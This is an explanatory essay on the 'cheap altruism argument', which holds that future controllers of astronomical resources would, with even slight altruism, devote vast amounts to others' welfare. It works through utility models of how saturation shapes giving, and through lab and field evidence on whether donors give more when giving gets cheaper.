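# The cheap altruism argument for good futures under vast abundance

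## The argument, where it came from and the ideas it uses

The cheap altruism argument is an optimistic argument in ethics and economics about how good the long-term future is likely to be. If whoever decides what happens in that future commands resources on an astronomical scale, even a slight wish to help others would lead them to provide an enormous amount of benefit, because they would give up almost nothing they would miss. The argument does not depend on any improvement in human nature. It comes up mostly in debates over whether it would be good for a civilisation descended from ours to settle other stars and galaxies.

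A person on an ordinary income who cares a little about strangers gives them little, because every pound given is a pound less for rent and food. If that person's income rose a billionfold and their character stayed the same, giving would no longer compete with rent and food. The argument concerns what happens to the money left over after rent and food.

### Two versions

The reasoning comes in a modest version and a strong one, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Call any person, group or other agent that decides the use of a large stock of future resources a controller. The modest version then runs:

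1. Future controllers will hold astronomical resources and will choose deliberately what to do with them.
2. They will care at least slightly about the welfare of others.
3. A controller who cares slightly about the welfare of others will spend at least a tiny share of its resources on it.
4. A tiny share of an astronomical stock is enough to create an enormous amount of welfare.
5. So controllers will deliberately create an enormous amount of welfare.

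The strong version keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with a claim about shares:

3. What a controller wants for itself soon saturates: past some point, further resources hardly satisfy it any better. Its wish to help others saturates far more slowly, or never.
4. As its wealth grows, the share it spends on others therefore rises towards the whole.
5. So nearly all of the resources will go to helping others.

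Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill state the strong version in similar terms in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They expect advanced AI to make society's decision-makers millions or even billions of times richer than today's. The argument is that even a weak preference for promoting the good would lead people that rich to spend almost everything on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept only part of this. They think that if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever preferences have the slowest diminishing returns, but those preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might want two thousand years of bliss exactly twice as much as one thousand, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. They also allow that humanity may never choose its future, so that evolutionary pressures explain the outcome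 better than any decision does, in which case both versions fail at the first premise.

Suppose controllers devote one millionth of all resources to the welfare of others. The result would be enormously good compared with the present world, as the modest version of the argument claims. But it would lose 99.9999 per cent of the value those resources could have produced, at least if value grows in proportion to resources. It would therefore fall far short of the stronger version's claim of a near-best future, meaning one that achieves most of the achievable value. The modest version also leaves open how the other 999,999 parts are used. If their use causes suffering, the total value could still be negative.

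### The size of the stock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put the scale of the matter in front of ethicists. With very advanced technology, he argued, the accessible region of the universe could sustain a very large population of people living happy lives, so every year of delay in settling it has an opportunity cost in lives that nobody gets to live. (His practical lesson was that utilitarians should put safety before speed, since a catastrophe would forfeit everything and a delay forfeits very little.)

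*The Edges of Our Universe* (Toby Ord, 2021) is the fullest source on the physical limits. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, a signal that left Earth today at the speed of light could only ever reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this sphere the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A separate calculation in *A Map of the Universe* finds that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars in total, which is within Ord's range. Bostrom uses a lower count of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars and estimates that they could support around 10³⁵ biological human lives in total. He estimates around 10⁵⁸ lives if the minds are digital, but this larger figure matters morally only if digital minds can have experiences.

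One millionth of Ord's galaxies is 20,000 galaxies, and one millionth of Bostrom's lower figure is 10²⁹ human lives, more than ten billion billion times the number of people alive today. A controller who kept 99.9999 per cent of the resources for other purposes could still support all of those lives.

These are upper bounds, as Ord says. A civilisation whose ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, it might never leave the Milky Way. About 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and may never be usable. Ord also notes that the analysis will need redoing if the standard model of cosmic expansion is wrong. But the modest version of the argument can still work with far less matter. If everybody were confined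 to one galaxy of 200 billion stars, a millionth of the stock would still be 200,000 stars. If each supported as many people as the Sun does now, that would be well over a thousand trillion people at any one time. The premise about scale is therefore the safest in the argument, and the doubtful premises are those about what controllers want.

### Preferences, weights and diminishing returns

Economists and philosophers distinguish self-regarding from other-regarding preferences, a distinction that the ordinary word "selfish" blurs. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) defines a self-regarding preference as one that depends on how the agent expects the preferred state of affairs to affect the agent, and an other-regarding preference as one that does not. Parents, for example, want their children to be happy, and would want it even if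 they were never to find out. Self-regarding preferences can lead to acts that help others, as trade does, and other-regarding preferences can be vicious. In one of the paper's examples, a soldier who wants the enemy dead in order to take their land has a self-regarding preference, but a soldier who hates the enemy and would want them to suffer even with nothing to gain has an other-regarding one. Other-regarding preferences can also be neutral, such as a wish that some beautiful thing should exist. The second premise of the argument therefore requires preferences that are kind as well as other-regarding.

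An agent's altruistic weight measures how kind it is, by how much it values a unit of benefit to someone else relative to a unit of benefit to itself. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives an example in which Zoë shares prize money with Yvonne. When each receives £120, Zoë would give up at most £4 for Yvonne to get another £10. At that point she values a pound for Yvonne about as much as 40p for herself, so her altruistic weight is roughly 0.4. The cheap altruism argument assumes far less generosity than this, and its defenders would like it to work for a weight of one in a million.

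At ordinary levels of wealth such a weight has almost no effect, since an agent with it would give up a pound only if others gained at least a million pounds' worth of benefit. This changes as the agent gets richer, because marginal utility, the extra satisfaction an agent gets from one more unit of spending, falls. On one common assumption, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how growing resources make conflicts easier to settle, gives the example that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much to a person as going from $100 million to $200 million. It follows that an extra dollar is worth a thousandth as much to someone a thousand times richer.

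By the same reasoning, if a controller is a billion times richer than a comfortable person today, one more pound spent on itself brings it a billionth of the satisfaction it would bring that person. A pound spent on somebody with ordinary needs still does as much good as before. Even if the controller gives that good only a millionth of the weight it gives its own satisfaction, the good counts for a thousand times more than the comfort it could buy itself, so it gives the pound away. How much of its total wealth it gives away depends on how fast each preference saturates, and a logarithm is only one possible way to model that.

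Eight billion people with ordinary needs can absorb only so much help, so an altruism confined to people who already exist would also saturate, at a level that is trivial beside 20 billion galaxies. For slight kindness to produce astronomical benefit, controllers must be willing to create new happy lives, and creating them must count as making the world better. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume this. They hold the total view, which adds up welfare across all beings whenever they live, so that two happy beings are twice as good as one.

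Not everyone holds this view. A person who thinks we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create new happy people could accept every premise about wealth and motive and still find the result unimpressive. Suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, pose a bigger problem for the argument. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that on strongly suffering-focused views, settling space may look undesirable even if the ratio of happiness to suffering became far better than it is today, because the happy lives would count for little while the total amount of suffering multiplied.

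Nobody knows which future will come about, so writers on the subject compare prospects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a future worth 100, with a future worth nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 10. If the other future is worth minus 20 instead, the expected value is minus 8. Someone who thinks the cheap altruism argument probably fails may still get most of their optimism from the chance that it succeeds, but a moderately bad outcome can outweigh a very good one if it is likely enough.

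### Where the argument came from

The cheap altruism argument grew out of essays and the discussions under them, not a single paper. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, considered whether a civilisation that wanted to fill space with happy lives would lose out to one that wanted only to expand. One reader worried that settlers would create suffering minds as workers or entertainment, and that most people seemed not to care. Shulman replied with a short version of the argument, which assumed that minds descended from ours were in charge. He said people like to create happiness when it takes few resources, and like to address moral concerns, much as they do by buying carbon offsets. With very few extra resources, they could offset the suffering by creating some minds designed purely for happiness. A passionate minority could in this way make up for a much larger number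 of unpleasant simulated lives. The reader conceded that they had perhaps been somewhat too pessimistic.

A year later, Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) described two different pictures people have of where a good future would come from. In the first, decision-makers whose own lives are morally valuable want the best for themselves and bargain with one another, and the result is a world that is good to live in. In the second, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good on purpose. The choice between these pictures affects what to do now. People who believe the first should look after markets, governments and the smooth running of society, and help others see what really makes them happy. Those who believe the second should care more about what future people will value and how much influence the altruists among them will have.

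Christiano thought most of the value would come from deliberate effort, even if altruists were few. His main reason was that self-interested people may build a world that is good for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that later generations are of a kind that enjoys being alive. He could imagine a future full of minds that crave survival but feel no joy, and he saw no self-interested reason for such minds to change themselves.

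Moorhouse and MacAskill later tested the bargaining picture more rigorously and judged it a little more favourably. Material wealth is its best precedent, because people pursuing their own gain enriched the whole world, though hardly any of them set out to. Wellbeing might increase in the same way if, for example, good experiences tend to convince those who have them that they are good, so that everybody ends up seeking the same valuable things. Even then, people would have no self-interested reason to create additional good lives, and some reason to create bad ones, such as those of digital servants, where that was convenient. This seems right, and it explains why the argument needs altruism. The cheap altruism argument falls under Christiano's second picture but requires less of people, since a trace of altruism in each ordinary, mostly selfish controller would be enough.

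In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz applied this idea to the beings with least power to look after themselves. Future agents might create vast numbers of sentient "tools", such as farmed animals and digital minds made to do work, which could far outnumber the agents in charge. Since minds designed to be happy would yield much more welfare for the same resources than minds designed for a task, a little concern for such beings could do a lot of good even if most agents had none. The most recent addition, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), extends the reasoning to many owners at once. If enough people care even a little about a shared goal and can coordinate to fund it, they may move all their spending to it, and then the strength of their altruism matters less than what the goal is. Forethought adds that the shared goal could be worthless or bad, and that people who always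 give a fixed fraction of their resources, however much good those resources could do, would not shift their spending in this way.

Those last qualifications lead to the main challenges, all of which grant that future controllers will be extremely rich. A controller who is indifferent to others gives their welfare a weight of zero and so will devote no resources to it, however few it would take, and may harm them as a by-product of other projects. A controller with a slight wish to see others suffer could use the same abundance to cause suffering on as enormous a scale as a slightly kind one could help. Slightly kind controllers must still divide their resources between helping others and everything else they want without limit, such as copies of themselves, monuments or the triumph of a mistaken ideology.

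## How a very rich agent divides resources between itself and others

Whether a slightly kind controller gives away nearly everything or nothing depends more on how quickly its wants saturate than on how kind it is. Economists study such choices with simple models in which an agent divides a fixed amount of wealth between two uses to maximize its total satisfaction.

### The basic calculation

Let the agent's wealth be W. It spends x on itself and y on others, so x + y = W, and its total satisfaction is

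a ln(x) + b y

The agent's utility has two terms. The first is its satisfaction from its own consumption, which rises with the logarithm of that consumption. The second is its satisfaction from helping others, which rises in proportion to the amount of help. One unit of wealth is what a comfortable person spends today. When the agent consumes one unit, extra spending on itself is worth a per unit and spending on others is worth b per unit, so b/a serves as its altruistic weight.

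An extra unit the agent spends on itself adds a/x, which shrinks as x grows, while an extra unit spent on others always adds b. The agent therefore spends on itself until a/x falls to b, at x = a/b, and gives away the remaining W − a/b. If it owns less than a/b, it gives nothing.

If a = 1 and b = one millionth, the agent keeps its first million units and gives away the rest. It gives away half of its resources when it has two million units, 99.9 per cent when it has a billion, and 99.9999 per cent when it has a trillion.

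The altruistic weight, b, determines only how rich the agent must be before it starts giving. An agent a thousand times less kind, with a weight of one in a billion, would still keep only a billion units out of a trillion and give away the other 99.9 per cent. If each unit spent on others did a hundred times as much good, b would rise a hundredfold and the threshold would fall from a million units to ten thousand, just as it would if the agent were a hundred times kinder. An agent with b = 0 never gives, however rich it is.

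Moorhouse and MacAskill write the argument in a more general form, f(x) + y, where x is what the agent spends on itself and y is what it spends on others. The function f is strictly concave, meaning that each further unit the agent spends on itself adds less than the one before. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. The agent gives only if, at a level of wealth it actually reaches, an extra unit spent on itself adds less than 1, the value of a unit spent on others. Strict concavity doesn't guarantee this. If f(x) is 2x + ln(x), for example, an extra unit spent on itself always adds more than 2, so the agent never gives anything.

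The wealth at which the agent starts giving depends heavily on the curvature of its utility from spending on itself. Suppose the satisfaction from each extra unit falls as 1/x^ρ, where x is the amount it already spends on itself and ρ = 1 is the logarithmic case. With an altruistic weight of one in a million, the agent keeps a thousand units for itself if ρ is 2, a million if ρ is 1 and a trillion if ρ is one half. A controller a billion times richer than a comfortable person would start giving only if ρ were above two thirds. That seems a reasonable assumption for ordinary consumption, since Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), think a value above one is likely.

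### Other shapes of preference

Suppose that helping also has logarithmic returns, so that the agent maximises a ln(x) + b ln(y). It now equalises a/x and b/y, so y is always b/a times x. In this case, known as Cobb-Douglas, the agent gives the fraction b/(a + b) of its wealth however rich it becomes. With a weight of one in a million on helping, it gives about two units out of two million, or about a million out of a trillion. The strong version of the cheap altruism argument fails for such an agent, but the modest version still holds because it needs only a tiny share. If helping becomes cheaper, the fraction stays the same, but the same money does more good. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* suggests that people's giving today roughly fits this pattern.

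An agent whose self-regarding preference is linear maximises a x + b y, where x is what it spends on itself and y is what it spends on others. However rich it is, it spends everything on whichever has the larger coefficient. If its altruistic weight is below one, it gives nothing, so a weight of 0.99 does others no more good than a weight of one in a million. If helping became cheap enough for b to exceed a, the agent would switch its entire fortune to others at once.

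When both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, the kind whose returns fall more slowly eventually takes up nearly all of the budget as wealth grows. Suppose an agent gets ln(x) satisfaction from spending x units on itself and a millionth of 2√y from spending y units on others. With two million units, it gives away about four. With a trillion, it gives away 38 per cent, and with a million trillion, 99.9 per cent. If it instead gets 2√x from spending on itself and a millionth of ln(y) from spending on others, it gives away only one unit out of a trillion. In that case, the amount it gives still grows without limit as it gets richer, but the share falls towards zero.

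The table puts these cases side by side, with an altruistic weight of one in a million throughout.

| Satisfaction from self-spending | Satisfaction from helping | Share given at 2 million units | Share given at 1 trillion units | As wealth grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Linear | 50% | 99.9999% | Rises towards the whole |
| Logarithmic | Square root | 0.0002% | 38% | Rises towards the whole |
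| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | Stays the same |
| Square root | Logarithmic | Under a billionth | A trillionth | Falls towards nothing |
| Linear | Linear | Nothing | Nothing | Stays at nothing |
| Logarithmic, plus a linear want stronger than the altruism | Linear | Nothing | Nothing | Stays at nothing |

There is a general condition behind the table. Write u′ for the marginal utility of self-spending and v′ for that of helping. The share given rises towards the whole exactly when, for every fraction k, however small, there is a level of wealth beyond which

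u′(kW) < v′((1 − k)W)

Suppose an agent keeps one per cent of its wealth for itself and, once it is rich enough, would still rather spend the next unit on others. If the same is true at a tenth of a per cent, a hundredth, and every smaller share, then the share it keeps shrinks towards zero as its wealth grows. An agent with several wants must pass this test for all of them together. If several of its wants are linear, the whole surplus goes to the strongest, so altruism gets nothing if it is even slightly weaker than another linear want.

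A condition about unlimited wealth can mislead because resources are finite. An agent with ρ = 0.01 satisfies the condition, since its self-regarding wants eventually saturate, but they do so extremely slowly. If it places a weight of one in a million on others, it would begin to give only after keeping 10⁶⁰⁰ units for itself. For comparison, Ord's highest count of reachable stars is 10²³.

### Slow-saturating wants that are not kind

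Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the mathematics but object that the desire that saturates most slowly need not be altruistic. They suggest that a person might want longer bliss, galaxies to own, ever more shrines to themselves, or more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. A person might also want 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Ideological aims could be just as hard to satisfy.

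A self-interested want that never saturates can leave nothing for altruism, as a worked example in Forethought's essay on moral public goods shows. One person owns $100 trillion. Their satisfaction from basic comforts is the square root of the dollars they spend on them. They also get 0.025 units of satisfaction from each dollar spent on simulations of themselves, and five trillionths of a unit from each dollar spent on flourishing civilisations. They spend $400 on comforts, the point at which another dollar of comfort would also add 0.025 units, and the rest on simulations. The civilisations get nothing, even though the basic wants saturate almost at once, as the cheap altruism argument requires.

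A more familiar case is the wish for a longer life. Hall and Jones asked whether it was rational for the United States to raise the share of its spending that went on health from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. In their basic model, lifetime satisfaction is the number of years lived multiplied by the satisfaction of each year. A third car adds little to a year that is already comfortable, but another comfortable year adds as much as the last one did. The best ratio of health spending to other spending is therefore the percentage increase in lifespan from 1 per cent more health spending, divided by the percentage increase in each year's satisfaction from 1 per cent more consumption. The second figure falls as people grow richer, so the health share rises, and in most of their projections it passes 30 per cent by the middle of this century. The model doesn't include altruism,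 and people spend the money they no longer need for consumption on extending their own lives.

Taken further, this reasoning reverses the result of the basic calculation. Suppose a controller can extend its life using no resources beyond what it consumes in the extra years. If it consumes c a year and gets satisfaction u(c) from each year, its wealth W lasts W/c years and yields W × u(c)/c in total. The best c maximises u(c)/c and doesn't depend on W, so total satisfaction rises in proportion to W. If u(c) is 1 + ln(c), for instance, the best plan is to consume one unit a year, and each unit of wealth yields one unit of satisfaction. This agent gives nothing, even though it has the same logarithmic term and altruistic weight as the one that gave away 99.9999 per cent of a trillion units.

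The result depends on the agent being able to buy an unlimited number of years. Hall and Jones point out that health spending would stop rising if nobody could live past 100. Likewise, if the agent could live at most a billion years, it would start giving again, but only after keeping a million units for each year, or 10¹⁵ in all. The result also requires the agent to value its billionth year as much as its first. Past health spending isn't evidence that people value extra years this way, because Hall and Jones find that the share spent on health would rise even with steeply diminishing returns to extra years.

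There is better evidence that some rich people want wealth for its own sake. People who saved only to spend later would put much of their money into annuities, which pay an income until death. In the American survey data used in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll 2000), the average household over 65 had about 55 per cent of its wealth in that form (counting its home), but the richest one per cent had only 10 per cent. Saving for heirs does not explain the gap either. Only 2 per cent of the richest households called an inheritance their most important reason to save, and practically none of the wealthy elderly without children said that they usually spent more than their income. Carroll concludes that the richest either enjoy accumulation in itself or get something like power or status from unspent money. His model is the one with two diminishing returns, with holding money as the second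 use. This preference is real, saturates slowly and is not altruistic, so it is harder to dismiss than shrines. But holding wealth only postpones the decision about what to do with it. Andrew Carnegie, whom Carroll mentions, gave away over 90 per cent of his fortune before he died.

An agent that wants to beat a rival will put only a limited amount into the contest, even as the rival gets richer, if the value of winning has a ceiling. Let V be the most satisfaction that winning could bring, and let b be the altruistic weight. Spending z units on the contest gains the agent at most V, while spending them on others gains it bz, so it will never put more than V/b into the contest. If winning is worth a thousand units of satisfaction and the altruistic weight is one in a million, the agent will drop out rather than spend more than a billion units, whatever the rival does. This limit applies to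 a controller who just wants more art installations than its rival. If the controller instead cares equally about every additional installation in its lead, the value of winning has no ceiling and it may spend everything. The same limit holds for fame, curiosity or any other want that could in principle be satisfied, as long as the altruism itself is linear.

So the objection depends on self-regarding wants that stay close to linear over astronomical amounts of resources. Such wants are coherent, but Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that hardly anyone today has preferences on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. They guess that altruists would be about ten times more common among people with roughly linear preferences than in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, then about one in a hundred people with roughly linear preferences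 would be, and the other 99 would want something else. They also expect this ratio of ten to fall, because great wealth and better advice could reveal unlimited wants in many other people.

Forethought adds, in the argument's favour, that people will never visit most of the galaxies they might control, so what they get out of them will be mainly moral or ideological. This rules out personal luxury as a reason to want those galaxies, but not copies of oneself, shrines or ownership, since none of these requires the owner to be there. A galaxy of shrines would be worth nothing to anyone but its owner. A galaxy of blissful copies of a selfish person would be a good outcome on the total view, even though nobody made them out of kindness, because each copy counts for as much as any other blissful being. It might still be far from the best use of a galaxy, especially if variety matters.

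### Whether the value of helping is linear

The other half of the basic calculation, the term b y, is linear, so the thousandth galaxy of happy people adds as much value as the first. Forethought gives two theoretical reasons to expect altruistic value to be linear.

One is separability, the principle that the value of doing good here does not depend on what exists in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it precisely. Let X and Y be two populations between which someone can choose, and Z a population that will exist either way. A view is separable if X with Z is better than Y with Z exactly when X is better than Y, so that one can always ignore Z. Given some standard technical conditions, the only separable views are those on which value rises linearly with the number of people at a given level of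 welfare. (Being linear in people is not quite being linear in resources, but over very large regions the universe is much the same everywhere, so twice the resources should support about twice the people.)

Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average welfare, is not separable. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating the new people is better on the total view if there are enough of them, but never on the average view, because average welfare would stay below 1.5 instead of rising to 2.

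The other reason for linearity is that any one controller affects only a small part of a large universe. Even if the value of the whole universe has diminishing returns, a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses this to argue that a view that caps the value of the whole universe will in practice be linear in anything humanity could do. Tarsney and Thomas prove related results about populations. As the unaffected population grows, the average view's rankings approach those of a view that adds up how far each life is above or below that population's average. In the example, once there are more than 30 billion other beings with a welfare of zero, the average view also ranks creating ten billion new people above raising the welfare of the existing ones. On cautious assumptions, they estimate that around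 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived on Earth.

Not every view becomes additive in the ordinary sense in a large world. One exception gives people geometrically less weight the higher they rank in well-being, and it can imply that adding excellent lives to a large world makes things worse. Someone could also count only what lies in their own causal future, which would exclude most of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas reply that if two people both follow the average view with this restriction, they can end up with an outcome that both think is worse than another they could have had, even if they agree on all the facts.

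A bigger difficulty is that the background population has to be large compared with what the controller adds. Suppose the 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates had an average welfare of zero and a controller created lives with a welfare of 1.5. On the average view, the first 5 × 10²⁰ lives would achieve half of the possible improvement. Bostrom's estimates of how many century-long lives the future could contain go as high as 10³², and all the lives after the first 5 × 10²⁰ could contribute only the other half. Value would be roughly linear over that range only if there were far larger populations elsewhere in the universe, which Tarsney and Thomas consider possible but do not claim to know. Those unseen populations would have to be larger the more of the universe the controller owned.

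Even if they exist, a large background makes the agent's satisfaction rise more slowly with the amount it gives, as well as more linearly. Suppose the agent gets satisfaction b ln(G + y) from the state of the world, where G is the amount of good that exists without it. It now compares a/x with b/(G + y), and it gives something only if its wealth exceeds aG/b. If b is a millionth of a, the agent must own more than a million times G before it gives anything. But the argument for linearity assumed that G was much larger than anything the agent could own, so the agent gives nothing even though its altruism is almost perfectly linear. This doesn't affect Tarsney and Thomas's results, which concern which of two worlds is better, not how much comfort anyone would give up for the better one.

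Defenders of linearity can answer that people already live in this large universe. If someone will give up a pound today so that a stranger gets a million pounds' worth of benefit, that willingness already reflects however much good exists elsewhere, so it should hold steady as they give more. This is a good answer for anyone who cares about the universe as a whole. But a person who cares about one stranger's welfare in so vast a universe may well be concerned with something smaller, such as the people they can see or the good they have personally done, and that concern can saturate.

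*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that true benevolence is a desire for the world to be better, and that wanting to make a difference can conflict with it. *No Easy Eutopia* describes one such conflict. A person who puts an upper limit on the value of their own contribution can reject a gamble that gives the world at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value as the one they choose. These objections, like the case for separability, are strong reasons not to hold such a preference, but weak evidence that future controllers won't hold it. A controller might be satisfied once a hundred billion people were living wonderful lives around the Sun, which is the "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. It would use a negligible share of its resources to achieve that, and use the remaining galaxies for something else.

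### A person as two bargaining sub-agents

These calculations all assume that the agent weighs comfort and kindness on a single scale. Forethought also considers a person who is more like two parties sharing a budget, one caring only about the person's own goods and the other only about the shared good. They divide the budget by Nash bargaining, a standard rule from game theory that picks the division with the largest product of the parties' gains. Each party's gain is measured from what it would have if they failed to agree, in which case the person would spend nothing on either.

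If both parties' satisfaction follows the same kind of curve, say x^α for one and y^β for the other, the bargain maximises x^α y^β. This is the Cobb-Douglas case again, and the share that goes to others is β/(α + β) at any level of wealth. Because the rule multiplies gains, what counts is the percentage by which a party's satisfaction rises when its budget rises by one per cent, and for curves of this kind that percentage never changes. (Hall and Jones's ratio of health spending to consumption has the same form for the same reason, since they too maximise a product.)

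The share given to others rises with wealth if the self-regarding party's satisfaction is logarithmic in its resources, x, and the altruistic party's is linear in its resources, y. The bargain then maximises ln(1 + x) × y, where the 1 makes the self-regarding party's satisfaction zero when it spends nothing. One per cent more resources always raises the altruistic party's satisfaction by one per cent, but raises the self-regarding party's by a smaller percentage as x grows, so the altruistic party gets a growing share of each new unit. If the two have equal bargaining power, the person gives about 77 per cent of a hundred units, 92 per cent of two million and 96 per cent of a trillion.

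Assuming equal bargaining power overstates the altruistic party's influence in someone who is only slightly kind. If that party has a millionth of the bargaining power, the person gives away about 0.003 per cent of a trillion units, whereas in the basic calculation an agent with a weight of one in a million gave away almost all of it. The share rises only logarithmically with wealth, and would not reach one half until the number of units the person owned had more than 400,000 digits.

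Making help cheaper doesn't change the division in either version of the bargain. If every pound did a thousand times as much good, the altruistic party's gain would be a thousand times larger under every possible division, so the same division would still give the largest product of the parties' gains. A person who divided resources this way would give a larger share on becoming richer, at least in the logarithmic case, but would give no more on learning that help had become cheaper.

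## Whether people give more when helping becomes cheaper

Economists test which of these patterns real people follow by varying the price of giving, which is what a donor pays for each dollar that reaches someone else. The price falls from a dollar to 50 cents if a sponsor matches donations dollar for dollar, or if a tax refund returns half the gift. A donor who spends the same amount then buys twice as much help, which is all the modest version of the cheap altruism argument requires. The strong version requires donors to spend a growing share of what they own on others as help gets cheaper or as they get richer.

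### Dividing money at different prices

The clearest evidence that people give away a larger share of their resources when giving becomes cheaper comes from the laboratory. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students each make eight or eleven choices about how to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. A token was worth between one and four points, often more to one student than to the other, so giving the other student a point cost between a quarter of a point and four points. The experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it out at ten cents a point.

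On average, the students passed on 9 per cent of their tokens at a price of four, 23 per cent at a price of one and 37 per cent at a price of a quarter. So as giving got cheaper, they gave up more tokens, and each token also bought more for the recipient. All but three students passed, or came very close to passing, a test called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which checks whether one consistent set of preferences could explain all of a person's choices. Students choosing at random would have failed nearly four times in five. In *Giving according to GARP*, a later assessment of the experiment, Eckel (2021) concludes that people's gifts respond to price and budget much as their shopping does. However, a bigger budget did not raise the share given. At a price of one, the students gave away 24.5 per cent of $6, 16.9 per cent of $8 and 23 per cent of $10, but differences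 of a few dollars are weak evidence of how people would treat fortunes.

These averages mix people with quite different aims. Forty students kept everything at every price. Another 25 always left both people with the same amount, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which makes the total as large as possible. Andreoni and Miller sorted the other hundred by which of these patterns they came closest to and fitted a curve to each group. On that curve, the share a student gives away at price p is

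p^r / (p^r + A)

where A reflects how far the group favours itself and r how its spending responds to price. For the roughly selfish students A was 20.2 and r was −1.64, so their giving climbs steeply as p falls. For the rough equalisers r was 0.26, so theirs shrinks. The table shows what the fitted curves and the three exact patterns imply at three prices, the last of them far below anything in the experiment.

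| Type of student | Share of students | Given at a price of 1 | Given at a price of 1/4 | Given at a price of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly selfish | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Roughly selfish | 24% | 5% | 32% | 99% |
| Exactly equalising | 14% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Roughly equalising | 16% | 38% | 30% | 16% |
| Exactly efficiency-seeking | 6% | Varies | 100% | 100% |
| Roughly efficiency-seeking | 16% | 28% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

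The roughly selfish students behave as the strong version of the argument predicts, giving away a twentieth of their money when giving is expensive and nearly all of it when giving is almost free. The equalisers give away less of their money as giving gets cheaper, because they want the two people to end up level and can achieve that with less. An equaliser with an astronomical fortune would still do the other person enormous good. Averaged over everyone, giving would reach about half of the money at a price of a hundredth. A further fall in price would not raise that share, since the exactly selfish would still give nothing and the equalisers would spend less and less.

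Andreoni and Miller warn that their predictions may weaken outside the prices they tested. Charity also rarely resembles their experiment, in which students had just been given small sums to divide with a single recipient, whose gain appeared on the page next to their own.

### Matched donations

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested the effect of price on real donors. In August 2005, a liberal American charity that campaigns on civil liberties wrote to 50,083 people who had given before. It sent a third of them, chosen at random, an ordinary appeal. It told the rest that a fellow member would add one, two or three dollars to every dollar they gave, so each dollar the charity received would cost the donor 50, 33 or 25 cents.

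The ordinary letters raised 81 cents each. Letters offering a match raised 97 cents on average, not counting the sponsor's money, an increase of 19 per cent. The size of the match made no detectable difference. Letters raised 94 cents at one to one, $1.03 at two to one and 94 cents at three to one. These estimates are imprecise, and the true difference in giving between the smallest and largest match could be about 25 cents in either direction. Even so, donors showed no sign of giving more when the price of getting a dollar to the charity fell from 50 cents to 25. With the sponsor's money included, the charity still received $3.75 a letter at three to one, compared with $1.87 at one to one.

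Larger matches worked about as well as smaller ones, so the 19 per cent increase may not be a response to price at all. Karlan and List suggest that a sponsor's offer can reassure people that the charity is sound or that the money is needed now. They also consider that some readers may have taken the match for a marketing trick and assumed the sponsor would pay anyway. If so, the experiment understates how people would respond to a price cut they believed in. The match raised giving by 55 per cent in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and hardly changed it elsewhere, which is hard to connect with price. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011), a follow-up with nearly 20,000 past donors, found only weak evidence that matches worked, and again no clear advantage for larger ones.

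*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combines 137 estimates from 26 papers on experiments of this kind. A price elasticity is the percentage change in donations for each one per cent change in price. For the money that charities receive, the average elasticity was −1.75, or −1.12 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. A large elasticity does not necessarily mean that donors paid more themselves. Where a paper reported no elasticity, Clochard and colleagues calculated one by dividing the proportional change in donations by the proportional change in price. By that formula, a one-to-one match gives an elasticity of −2 even if donors pay exactly what they would have paid anyway, because the charity's income doubles while the price falls by half.

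What donors pay out of their own pockets is a better guide to their motives, and its average elasticity was only −0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.14. The estimates behind this average imply that people pay about a fifth more of their own money when offered a one-to-one match and about a fifth less when offered a refund of half the gift, although the two offers set the same price. People seem to choose the figure on the cheque without thinking much about how much a sponsor will add or a refund will return.

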